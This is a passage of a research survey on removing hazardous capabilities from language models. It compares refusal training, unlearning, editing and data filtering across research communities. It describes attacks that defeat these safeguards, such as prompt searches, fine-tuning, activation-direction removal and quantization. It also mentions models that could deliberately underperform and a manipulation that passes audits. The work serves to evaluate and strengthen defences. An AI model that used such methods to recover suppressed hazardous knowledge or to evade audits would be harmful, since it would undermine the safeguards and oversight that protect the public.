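OpenAI's main reply concerns the third premise. The company expects someone making a biological weapon to need repeated help tailored to each problem, so one harmful answer would not be enough. It therefore relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans" to slow such a person down. If a project needed 20 prohibited answers and each attempt succeeded 8.5% of the time (Astra's failure rate on the cybersecurity jailbreaks), the person would need about 235 attempts on average. Each attempt would give the monitors a chance to notice.

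That calculation assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, which would be false if an attacker had a universal jailbreak. OpenAI also recognises that an attacker could split a cyberattack into harmless-looking steps across several accounts. The reply doesn't apply to targets such as a home address, because a single answer does all the damage.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Further training on two passages restored much of the accuracy on biology questions that RMU had removed. Developers also can't always identify the training that produced an ability. Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, yet the UK AI Security Institute found that the model performed about as well as Mythos 5 in simulated attacks on computer networks. Removing such an ability might also remove much of the model's skill at programming.

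A model's unwillingness to help may therefore be enough to protect against harms that take many steps, if the company hosts the model, monitors its use and can ban users. The company also has to keep the weights secret, and Anthropic's protections for chemical and biological risks include security against theft. A developer that publishes the weights can't monitor or ban the people who download them. For that developer, the weakness of the fourth premise means only that there may be no adequate method, which doesn't justify relying on refusal training.

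## How separate the communities are, and why

A developer who publishes a model's weights needs the removal method that best survives tampering, whichever community invented it. Finding that method is harder if each community tests only its own methods. Researchers often say this happens. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) write in *KnowledgeSmith* that editing and unlearning "are often treated as disjoint problems despite their conceptual overlap". But people who offer to join two fields have a reason to describe them as far apart, so the claim needs better evidence than such remarks.

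### Citations and co-authors

In *How Does Research Evolve?*, Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026) examined 32,559 papers published from 2015 to 2024 at major venues for language research, machine learning and computer vision. They used software to link papers with related claims or similar abstracts. For each pair of fields, they compared the number of links with the number expected if each paper were linked to others at random. From 2022 to 2024, links within a field were 2.1 to 2.7 times as common as this baseline predicts.

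Because the software inferred those links from the text, Muntakim and colleagues repeated the calculation with 138,049 real citations. The ratios fell slightly, to between 1.99 and 2.26. The ratio for vision papers, which make up 30% of the collection, was 2.12, so about 64% of their citations within the collection went to other vision papers. About 32% went to machine learning and less than 5% to language research.

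Papers do favor citing their own field more than random choice would predict, but that is a very low standard, because a paper on face recognition has good reasons to cite other vision papers. Some fields are also closer than others, since vision papers cited machine learning slightly more than the baseline predicts. The machine learning group contains only one conference, NeurIPS.

Co-authorship data show a similar separation along a different line, between AI safety and AI ethics. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 6,442 papers on either subject from 12 conferences and classified the authors by keywords in their papers. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field.

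Roytburg and Miller also call the connection between the camps fragile. Their stronger evidence is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other in five steps from co-author to co-author, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random. They also cite the best-connected 5% of authors, who lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the camps, but this figure was still 86.4% after shuffling because any large network of scientists depends heavily on a few prolific people. They acknowledge that co-authorship doesn't show who reads whom.

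Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to rate how far 3,536 safety and ethics papers engaged with the other field. The model classed 95.4% of them as "disengagement", which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe as a deliberate refusal to engage. But a paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field, and most papers on any narrow subject wouldn't.

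AI subfields have come to depend less on their own past work and more on other disciplines, according to *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study of 106,622 conference papers from 2000 to 2024. This is compatible with the results from Muntakim and colleagues, because a field can draw more on other disciplines than it did in 2000 and still mostly cite itself.

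None of these studies measures the five communities, whose members are spread across the groups that the studies compare. Cao and Yang, and later Bourtoule and colleagues, presented their work on data deletion at a computer security conference. INLP appeared at a language conference, Erased Stable Diffusion at a vision conference, and both ROME and LEACE at NeurIPS. The division into safety and ethics doesn't match the five communities either. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts privacy as ethics and capability control as safety, which would put unlearning researchers on both sides.

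There appears to be no published citation study of the five communities themselves, although a suitable method exists. Cunningham and Greene (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*, sort papers into groups by their citations and then measure

citation rate = citations between two groups ÷ (papers in one group × papers in the other)

Suppose there are 300 papers on unlearning and 200 on editing, with 240 citations between the two groups. That is 0.4% of the 60,000 possible pairs. Cunningham and Greene compare the actual rate with a prediction based on how similar the groups' contents are and which other groups they cite. If the prediction were 1%, 360 citations would be missing, which would count as a knowledge gap. This is a fairer test than a comparison with random citation because it predicts few citations between papers on unrelated subjects.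 Cunningham and Greene applied it to research into explaining AI decisions and found isolated application areas and gaps between related topics.

### Whose methods appear in whose experiments

A citation is weak evidence of contact between communities, since researchers can mention a method without trying it. *RASteer* (2026), on using activation steering to erase concepts from image generators, lists the model-editing methods ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and WISE in its references. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) discusses unlearning, model editing and linear concept erasure under one heading. Baselines are better evidence, because researchers have to get these existing methods working to compare them with their own.

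Li, Wang and colleagues, who tested editing methods as a way to unlearn, complain that most technical papers on unlearning don't include editing baselines. They cite three examples, too few to establish "most". They also say that some standard unlearning baselines, such as gradient ascent, came from work on image classifiers and were not designed for models that write text. If so, a new unlearning method may look good partly because the baselines are weak.

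The table shows the main methods compared in nine experiments.

| Experiment | Methods compared | Communities they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues | MEMIT, ROME | Model editing |
| Akbari and colleagues | Obliviator, earlier erasure methods | Concept erasure |
| Dang and colleagues | RMU, Adaptive RMU, LLMU | Unlearning |
| Maini and colleagues | Gradient ascent and variants; training to answer "I don't know" | Unlearning, refusal training |
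| Hossain and Kagal | ROME, WISE, IKE; four unlearning methods | Model editing, unlearning |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | Five editing methods; four unlearning methods | Model editing, unlearning |
| Luo and colleagues | AlphaEdit; ReLearn | Model editing, unlearning |
| Zou and colleagues, on circuit breakers | Rerouting; RMU's loss; a model trained against attacks | Representation engineering, unlearning, refusal training |
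| Sheshadri and colleagues | Latent adversarial training, added to refusal training, gradient ascent and RMU | Representation engineering, unlearning, refusal training |

These nine show that the communities are not completely isolated from one another, but they are not a random sample, so we can't infer from them how common such comparisons are. All six experiments that mix communities date from 2024 or later.

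None of the nine compares the projections from INLP or LEACE with another community's methods. One reason may be that researchers judge projections by a classifier's accuracy and edits by what the model writes, so anyone comparing the two would first have to choose which result matters.

Software is another obstacle. Li, Wang and colleagues took all their editing methods from a toolkit called EasyEdit and their unlearning methods from the code for PISTOL, an unlearning dataset. The methods also need different inputs. Two of the four unlearning methods train on a retain set, which the editing methods don't use, and Li, Wang and colleagues note that this might be unfair to the editing methods.

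Sometimes the separation reflects a real difference in the task. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that editing one fact at a time was less effective for removing whole concepts, such as uranium. A researcher studying how to remove virology knowledge from a model may therefore have a good reason to leave out ROME, which edits individual facts. The omission is harder to defend when the target is a list of facts about one person.

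### Different motives and adversaries

The communities began with different problems, such as deletion requests, biased decisions and outdated facts. They therefore assumed different adversaries, which led them to use different tests.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a first, very small measurement of how testing habits differ within AI safety. One researcher checked ten papers for tests of worst-case behaviour. All four papers on attacks or robustness included such tests, and none of the six on interpretability or training from human feedback did. A sample of ten papers, judged by one person, can't establish a pattern. The choice of categories also partly determines the result, because a paper about attacks can hardly avoid testing them.

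In 2023 some AI safety researchers began to treat the separate methods as ways to solve the same problem. They worried that fine-tuning hides dangerous abilities without removing them, so they looked for methods that might remove them. Their candidates included model editing, changes to activations, concept erasure, latent adversarial training, unlearning and filtering the training data. They also noticed that editing researchers mostly changed facts, that researchers who worked on activations mostly changed tendencies such as dishonesty, and that few people worked on removing skills.

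A common objection to academic research on unlearning was that its threat model was too narrow to help with dangerous knowledge. The 2023 NeurIPS contest, for example, asked teams to delete the influence of chosen photographs. If dangerous knowledge came from a few identifiable documents, a developer could leave them out before training. Deleting individual examples does little to remove knowledge that a model pieces together from many harmless textbooks, which is the harder problem.

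The objection described the contest fairly, but it is a poor criticism of people who were trying to honour deletion requests. It became less accurate within months, when the WMDP benchmark made hazardous knowledge a standard target for unlearning. In January 2025, however, Barez and colleagues still described privacy and data removal as the main focus of existing work.

More recent overviews disagree about whether these methods belong together. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists unlearning and steering as separate research agendas. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) groups training from human feedback, unlearning and steering as "capability control". It argues for combining several kinds of control because each has characteristic weaknesses when used alone. Someone who accepts that argument has a practical reason to follow all the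 communities, since an added control is only useful if it doesn't fail in the same way as the others.

### Old ideas under new names

The best-documented case of two AI communities working on the same problem comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The case is closely related to this report's subject because language researchers in interpretability developed INLP, while much of the work on steering came from people concerned with AI safety.

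Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the split to a historical accident. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, while studying image models, to distinguish his approach from the usual one in computer vision, which highlighted the pixels that most affected an answer. His group turned to language models in 2021. Language researchers had already been looking inside such models for years. They had held a popular workshop on the subject since 2018, and their main conference had given it its own track in 2020. The newcomers built a separate community with its own forums and reading lists, and popular guides to the literature often began with work from 2021 or 2022.

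Such a reading list would miss the word-vector research that preceded steering. In 2013 language researchers were already doing arithmetic with word vectors. In the best-known example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Saphra and Wiegreffe see the clear influence of this work on steering vectors, including Turner and colleagues' subtraction of "Hate" from "Love". Critics of the older research had also pointed out that some interesting properties of word vectors didn't predict how a model would behave, which resembles the gap between detection and control in AxBench.

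Language researchers accused the newcomers of rediscovering their methods. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the newcomers replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. Financial and social rewards may have done more than this debate to bring the groups together. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that these rewards now encourage language researchers to call their own work "mechanistic".

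Some safety researchers have made the same accusation against their own field. Their main example is research on neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts. By 2012, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers were using the term *entanglement* for mixed representations, and a large literature on separating them followed. In 2016, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used *superposition* to describe how a word's vector combines the word's several meanings. In 2020, Olah and colleagues called the neurons *polysemantic* and also used the word "superposition", but at first they engaged little with the work on entanglement. The critics argued that two groups were now studying the same problem under different names, and that safety researchers were often advised to start projects instead of reading.

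Other safety researchers objected that reframing an old problem can be valuable in itself, and that "reinvention" was too strong a word for some of the similarities. They have a point about superposition. Its later form is the specific idea that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, and this idea led to sparse autoencoders, which try to recover those directions. But researchers can reframe a problem without ignoring earlier work, so this is only a partial defence.

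A resemblance between two methods is also weak evidence that one group ignored or copied another. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that several scientists normally make the same discovery independently. ROME's edit and LEACE's projection, which share a calculation for yes-or-no concepts, illustrate why. Both look for the smallest change to a set of vectors that meets a fixed condition, a problem with a standard least-squares solution. UCE's resemblance to MEMIT is simpler to explain, because David Bau and Yonatan Belinkov co-authored both papers.

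Names also determine what later researchers find. The authors of surveys usually start with a keyword search:

- *Machine Unlearning: A Comprehensive Survey* (2024) used the search string "unlearning OR machine unlearning", which returned 972 papers. The survey kept 261, all with "unlearning" in the title and abstract.
- *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) searched one large collection of preprints for titles that contain a form of "unlearn", though a manual search of other sources supplemented this.

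In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil and colleagues recovered facts that editing had supposedly deleted. That result matters to anyone working on unlearning, but neither search would find the paper by its title. A reader who relies on such surveys may conclude that the communities have little to do with each other, when the separation in the surveys comes from the search terms.

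### Shared words and shared tests

Researchers who use the same word may mean different things by it. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings of "mechanistic", ranging from research that identifies causes inside a model to any research by members of a particular community. "Unlearning" has at least two meanings, which Triantafillou and colleagues want to separate, and "concept erasure" can mean removing a concept from a model's activations or from the pictures a model generates.

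Vague words can still be useful. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer studied a zoology museum in California where amateur collectors, trappers and scientists cooperated without agreeing on what the work was for. In 1989 they called the specimens, maps and other things that made this possible *boundary objects*. Each group could use them for its own purposes.

Research on unlearning and research on editing have both used the TOFU benchmark. Maini and colleagues built it for comparisons with a retrained reference, Hossain and Kagal used it to test edits, and Li, Wang and colleagues used only its questions about the real world. The three groups could share material without first agreeing on what counts as successful removal, but readers may wrongly assume that their scores measure the same thing.

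A shared formula can mislead in the same way. Luo and colleagues describe editing and unlearning as one problem, in which training minimises

loss = error on the target questions + λ₁ × change in other answers + λ₂ × change in the weights

λ₁ and λ₂ weight the second and third terms. In this scheme, editing and unlearning differ only in the answers the model should give to the target questions. For the invented novelist, the desired answer would be "Lisbon" in editing and one that favours no city in unlearning.

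The formula clearly shows the overlap between the two fields, and Luo and colleagues say it also covers deletion methods such as those of Ginart and colleagues. But deletion doesn't aim for a neutral answer. A model that had become neutral about the novelist's birthplace would not match the retrained reference, which still gives Trieste as the answer.

The experiments are even further from deletion. Luo and colleagues tested one editing method and one unlearning method on 13 models, and set up the unlearning method to keep a *rewritten* fact. They justify this by saying that people need to update knowledge more often than they need to erase it. That may be true, but with this setup the "unlearning" results describe another way of replacing facts, and a company handling a deletion request could easily misread them.

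## When a capability counts as removed and not merely suppressed

A company choosing an "unlearning" method needs to know whether the method removes knowledge from a model or only stops the model from showing it. The survey *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by which of the two their designers intended. It lists gradient ascent and NPO under removal, and RMU, refusals, wrong answers and added instructions under suppression. But it also reviews evidence that many methods meant for removal behave like suppression.

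They also suggest that data protection law may require removal, while suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge. The second claim is plausible for a hosted model but doubtful for an open-weight one, which anyone can fine-tune.

### Three definitions of removal

Researchers who say that a model has lost something may mean any of the following:

- **It fails the questions.** The model no longer gives correct answers about the target.
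- **It matches a reference.** The model behaves like one that trained without the forget set or, for capability unlearning, without any material on the subject.
- **It is as costly to teach as a beginner.** Bringing the target back takes about as much data and computation as teaching it to a model that never had it.

The cost definition can be written as a ratio:

relative cost = cost of restoring the target to the changed model ÷ cost of teaching it to a model that never had it

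Suppose a model that never trained on virology takes 2,000 training steps to reach 60% on a virology test, and an unlearned model takes 40. The ratio of 40 to 2,000 is 0.02, which indicates that the capability was suppressed. A ratio near 1 would indicate that it was removed.

The definitions often give different results. A model retrained without the 3 withdrawn documents about the invented novelist matches its reference perfectly but doesn't fail the questions, since it still names Trieste. A model trained to decline every question about her fails them, but if a few steps of fine-tuning make it answer again, its relative cost is close to zero.

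Questioning a model takes little effort, which helps explain why researchers so often use no other test. The other two definitions require a model that hardly anyone has. Qiu and colleagues conclude that a retrained model usually can't serve as the reference for a large language model, and they restate the goal as no longer memorising the forget set while preserving everything else. That goal is easier to work with, but it doesn't specify how to tell whether the memory has gone.

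### The argument from relearning

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict answer. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine that it had been founded in 1949, and that a developer had trained a model on that history and then unlearned the date. If unlearning works, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way from those in the real world. In symbols,

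I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning procedure and I is *mutual information*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can rerun history to check this, so Deeb and Roger rely on an argument about two sets of facts, T and V:

1. Nobody can work out the facts in V from the facts in T.
2. Training on T therefore can't teach V to a model that has lost it.
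3. After training on T, the unlearned model answers questions about V correctly.
4. So the model still contained V.

Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn the birthplaces of 100 invented writers, and an attacker who knows 80 of those birthplaces then trains the model on them. If the model now gives the other 20 correctly, it must have retained them through the unlearning, because they weren't in the attacker's training data.

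Deeb and Roger unlearned both sets, retrained on T and tested on V. Most of the experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. Each dataset had five groups of 157 multiple-choice questions, four for T and one for V. Three datasets covered facts from pretraining, namely the years of 20th-century events, exam subjects from MMLU, and WMDP with overlapping questions taken out. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. The main measure was

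recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining ÷ original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three datasets when unlearning reduced accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the dataset of years so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining restored high accuracy on the forgotten dates.

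The argument depends heavily on its first premise. If T includes the date of a battle and V asks when the war took place, training on T teaches part of the answer. The original WMDP has this defect, since some of its questions draw on the same information and others test skills. The cleanest check used random birth years for invented people. A model that had never learned those birth years scored at most 31.2% on V after training on T, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

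Unlearning also looked more effective on those birthdays. The recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and training on wrong answers, though it remained high for RMU. Deeb and Roger had taught the model the birthdays by fine-tuning, and they suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easier to reverse. Models also learn about TOFU's invented authors through fine-tuning, so good results on TOFU may not carry over to knowledge from pretraining.

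### Format, willingness and shortcuts

Besides exposing stored facts, retraining on T may restore the model's ability to handle multiple-choice questions or stop it from refusing to answer. Neither effect undermines the argument, because a model that answers in the right format but hasn't stored the facts can only guess. Deeb and Roger in fact expect retraining to work by making the model more likely to give the answers it has stored.

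A more serious worry is that T teaches the model a trick for passing the test. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. If the original model scored 64%, that trick alone would produce a recovery rate of 72%. It can't explain the results for dates, because the answer choices there are all equally long. The recovery figures for WMDP therefore deserve less weight than those for dates, although both point the same way.

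Deeb and Roger also tried their test on a model that certainly still held the facts. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. Then they froze those layers and made the model unlearn some of the birthdays by training only the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

Recovering V shows that the model had kept it, but failing to recover V doesn't show that it is gone. A method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that exposing some facts doesn't expose the rest. Deeb and Roger also say that their test doesn't cover capabilities. Nobody can divide programming, for example, into two sets of skills so that practising one doesn't help with the other. The clearest test of removal is therefore unavailable, or at least much harder to interpret, for the targets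 that worry developers most.

### Recovery by rounding

Unlearned knowledge can also come back without further training. *Quantization*, a routine way to make a model smaller, stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to the nearest value on a coarse grid. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that this rounding can restore much of what unlearning had apparently removed, to about 89% in one example.

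Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, and compressing the model rounds each weight to the nearest 0.1. Both values round to 0.3, so the compressed model has the same weight it would have had without unlearning. Unlearning methods try to leave the rest of the model alone, which keeps their changes small, and rounding tends to erase small changes. If the forgotten knowledge returns after rounding, that is strong evidence that it was only suppressed, because rounding adds no information about the subject. This can happen without an attacker, when a user compresses the model to fit on a cheaper computer.

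Several papers try to prevent quantization from restoring what a model has unlearned. *QUAIL* (2026), which found recovery above 80% in some settings, adds a penalty that pushes the unlearned model's outputs further from the original's. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) concentrates the changes in a small set of added weights so that each change is larger. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) edits selected layers and counts how many of the edited weights round to a different value than before. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its forgetting mostly survives rounding to 8 and 4 bits, with some loss of utility at 4 bits.

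These remedies fix a real defect, but passing the rounding test shows only that a method's changes are large enough to survive compression. Changes that large can still suppress a fact without removing it.

### Why a little training undoes so much

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation based on how a model's activations vary across texts. The activations vary a great deal along a few directions, which the paper calls dominant components, and only slightly along thousands of others, which it calls minor components. Unlearning mostly moved the activations along the dominant components, and a relearning attack often reversed over 90% of that movement. The attack reversed much less of the movement along the minor components.

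With a simplified linear model of training, they derive

share recovered ≈ 1 − e^(−c × σ² × n)

where σ² is the variance along a component, n is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. Suppose one component has a variance of 100 and another has a variance of 1. By the time the attacker has recovered 90% of the change along the first, only about 2% has come back along the second.

Their remedy, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so training has to work on the minor ones. They combined it with RMU and two other techniques. *MLP Breaking* pushes the feed-forward layers' outputs away from their original directions, and *CIR* removes dominant directions from each training update. The table gives accuracy after retraining on T, except for the original model, whose figures are from before any unlearning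 or retraining. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 54.6% | 49.8% | 64.3% |
| RMU with MCU | 53.9% | 48.7% | 54.9% |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8% | 58.8% | 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 52.0% | 57.5% | 49.5% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% | 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 31.6% | 26.4% | 30.9% |

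MCU hardly helps RMU on the two hazardous subjects, but it adds a useful amount to CIR, which accounts for most of the improvement. The full combination kept accuracy on biology close to guessing after the attack, while the MMLU score fell only from 65.1% to 64.5%. Some evidence also supports the explanation. When Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of random directions instead of the dominant ones, accuracy on cybersecurity after retraining was 37.6%, no better than with CIR alone.

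Their main tests used relearning attacks, and they leave jailbreaks and quantization to future work. The formula also predicts slow recovery along the minor components, which doesn't show that nothing is left to recover. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that even very long retraining would not reliably rebuild these components. That may be true of the kind of training they analysed, but an attacker can use another kind.

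### Models that never saw the material

The natural yardstick is a model that never trained on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues built several, each with 6.9 billion weights, by filtering biology related to biological weapons out of the training data:

1. A language model compiled a list of technical terms from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set.
2. Software kept every document with fewer than two of these terms, which was about 92% of the pretraining collection.
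3. The strong filter discarded all the rest. A weaker version used a trained classifier in the last phase of training to rescue documents that looked harmless.

The complete process used less than 1% as much computation as training, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of general ability. The filtered models did no better than chance on the hazardous questions when they were scored by the probability they gave each answer separately, without being shown the choices.

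The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times what the best methods applied after training withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breakers, but it taught the filtered models nothing about the missing subject.

O'Brien and colleagues expect the main obstacle for an attacker to be collecting good data, since someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. Filtered models could still use dangerous information when a passage in the prompt supplied it. Adding circuit breakers blocked this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. Filtering also seems to work less well against tendencies such as toxicity. They suspect this is because precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model can pick up a tendency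 without any precise knowledge.

A filtered model has another weakness as a reference for unlearning. The strong filter was designed to remove too much rather than too little, and it discarded over 8% of the pretraining documents, so the model lacks some harmless scientific knowledge. It may also have been trained on a few hazardous passages that the list missed.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reduces the first of these errors by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. Documents can be the wrong unit to filter because a model may learn from fragments, as GPT-2 did when it picked up some French from phrases quoted in English pages. Rathi and Radford tried to prevent models from learning medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects, while keeping them competent in biology. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8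 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew, which is encouraging, though 1.8 billion weights is still small.

Some developers of biological models already rely on filtering training data. Evo 2's training data, for instance, exclude the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody had tested how well this safeguard resists tampering in such models.

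### Ignorance is no guarantee of slow learning

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that a model can lack information and still learn it quickly. Their simplest example is a model that outputs a × x, where x is 1 or −1 and the right answer is x. With a = 0, the output is always 0, so it reveals nothing about the answer. But the loss is ½(a − 1)², so one training step of size 1 takes a from 0 to 1 and makes every answer right. At a = 0, the model lacks the information by any reasonable definition, including a relative cost of 1, but it has no resistance to retraining.

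A model that has unlearned a task can also relearn it more slowly than a model that never learned it would learn it. In one test on a small language model, relearning took about 252 steps, compared with about 75 for a model that had never learned the task. *DETER* (2026) tries to produce a similar effect by using dangerous material during pretraining to make the subject harder to learn later. Slow relearning can therefore mean that something is obstructing the training, whether or not the knowledge has gone.

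Recovery time also depends on how a model is represented, because different sets of weights can compute exactly the same outputs but fine-tune at different speeds. Rosati and colleagues found that the filtered model's advantage in *Deep Ignorance* could disappear or even reverse when they represented the same models with different weights. Their attacks lasted a few hundred updates, while the original ones lasted up to 10,000 steps, so they go too far in calling the earlier results "simply artifacts" of representation. But they do show that models with the same knowledge can have different recovery times. Safety depends on the least effort that any attack needs, and testing ten attacks shows only that this minimum is no higher than the lowest of the ten.

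### Certifying removal without a reference

Most developers have no version of their model trained without the target data to compare with. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, studied what an auditor can establish without one. They trained nine small open models on invented facts, five times each, and built a reference for each of the 45 cases by repeating the training without the facts to be forgotten. They then examined 820 unlearned versions.

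Comparing an unlearned model with a reference model that never learned the material can still mislead an auditor if the test uses only the wordings from training. Some unlearned models closely matched the reference on those wordings, but on new ones they assigned the right answers about 17 times the probability expected from a model that had never learned them. Fixed pass marks were also unreliable, because the reference models, which are what perfect unlearning should produce, met all of the marks in only 1 of the 45 cases.

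Yang and Yeung had more success with a test that compares how a model performs on the facts it was meant to forget and on similar facts it was never trained on. If it does better on the first group, it has retained some information about them. In all 45 cases, the test rejected the model that still had the facts, and in 44 it accepted the reference model. However, the test needs enough facts to compare. Four forgotten facts and four unseen ones can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/70. An auditor who checks 20 models at once needs a value below 1/400 to reject any of them, so with eight facts the test could never reject a model, however much it had retained. With 16 unseen facts, the smallest value is 1/4,845, and the test rejected 498 of the 820 models.

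The test doesn't protect against deliberate deception. Yang and Yeung took models that knew the facts and subtracted 10 from the score of each right answer, making that answer about 22,000 times less likely relative to the alternatives. In 12 of the 45 cases, the result passed every check that used only outputs. The facts were all still in the weights, and a little retraining would have exposed them.

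Yang and Yeung also prove a more general result. Under certain assumptions, it is possible to choose a good unlearned model without a reference exactly when the available observations determine how well the retrained model would do. Suppose an auditor of the novelist's case can't see the 37 remaining documents. If those documents mention Trieste, a properly unlearned model should still name it, and if they don't, it should only guess. When the auditor's observations are the same in both cases, the auditor must give the same verdict in both, so one verdict will be wrong.

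TOFU fails this condition. Its retrained model has a fairly low loss on the forgotten answers, between 0.5 and 2, because the remaining profiles have a similar style. The loss on questions about untaught facts is around 8. No achievable amount of forgetting would have satisfied the test, so it rejected all 16 unlearned models in each of three runs. The theorem doesn't rule out certification by an auditor who can inspect the weights or the training process.

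### Whether the model is trying

If a model isn't trying to answer correctly, a low score doesn't show that it can't. A model trained to refuse isn't trying, and a sufficiently capable model might deliberately underperform for reasons of its own.

Fine-tuning a model on correct answers partly checks whether a capability is gone, because it trains the model to try. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to answer multiple-choice questions before testing them on medicine. The models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, which is much better evidence of ignorance than the same scores from a model trained to refuse. O'Brien and colleagues cite proposals to use resistance to many kinds of tampering in *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. They caution that their own attacks show only a lower bound on how badly a model could behave,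 since a better attack might elicit worse behavior.

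## What happened when methods from several communities took the same tests

By 2024, researchers had many ways to break a chatbot's refusals. Unlearning was supposed to be harder to break, because a model can't reveal knowledge it no longer has. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested this in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* by attacking unlearned models with methods used to break refusals. They treated one model with RMU, one with NPO and one with DPO, which trained it to refuse questions about hazardous knowledge. The original model answered 64.4% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, and the treated models scored between 27.9% and 29.9%.

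One attack only adds text to the prompt, which Łucki and colleagues found with an automated search they adapted to unlearned models. It raised accuracy to 53.9% for RMU, 49.0% for the refusal-trained model and 46.0% for NPO. Attacks that used the weights worked better. Removing certain directions from the activations, or fine-tuning on 10 unrelated examples, restored most of what RMU had suppressed. In the strongest test, the RMU model scored 64.7%, level with the original model.

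The adapted search succeeded, which supports Dang and colleagues' explanation of why a similar attack failed in the original WMDP experiments. Łucki and colleagues warn that methods that add noise to activations can look safer than they are.

They also question whether unlearning protects a model any better than refusal training. Their prompt-attack results support a more limited conclusion, since RMU did worse than refusal training and NPO did slightly better. NPO resisted attacks most consistently, which they took as a sign of deeper unlearning, but it also did more damage to the model's general abilities.

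Other researchers have since adopted the tests. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) used versions of them to see whether toxic language would return to models trained to avoid it.

### Eight methods on one model

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, ran a much broader comparison. They used eight methods to remove the same knowledge of hazardous biology from the same model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. Each method used 1,600 passages for the model to forget and up to 1,600 Wikipedia passages for it to retain.

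The methods came from several communities. Gradient difference and RMU are unlearning methods, ELM grew out of concept erasure, and rerouting is the circuit-breaker method from representation engineering. The researchers also combined RMU with latent adversarial training. The other three were:

- **Representation noising**, which trains the model's activations on harmful text to resemble random noise.
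- **PB&J** (PullBack and proJect), which projects out directions in the activations that matter for the forget set and little else. It is the closest of the eight to the projections used in concept erasure.
- **TAR** (Tamper Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa and other researchers introduced in 2024. During training, it repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for a few steps, then adjusts the weights so that the attack would achieve less.

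Che and colleagues saved eight versions of the model during each method's training and added a TAR model that its creators had published, for a total of 65. They tested each one with 11 recovery attacks. Each attack had to work on any question, so that it couldn't succeed by forcing one particular answer.

| Kind of test | Number | Access it assumes | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added text, written by a person, by another model or by a search | 5 | Prompts, though three of the searches also need the model's probabilities or weights to find the text | Accuracy rose by 1 to 14 percentage points in the best attack on each method |
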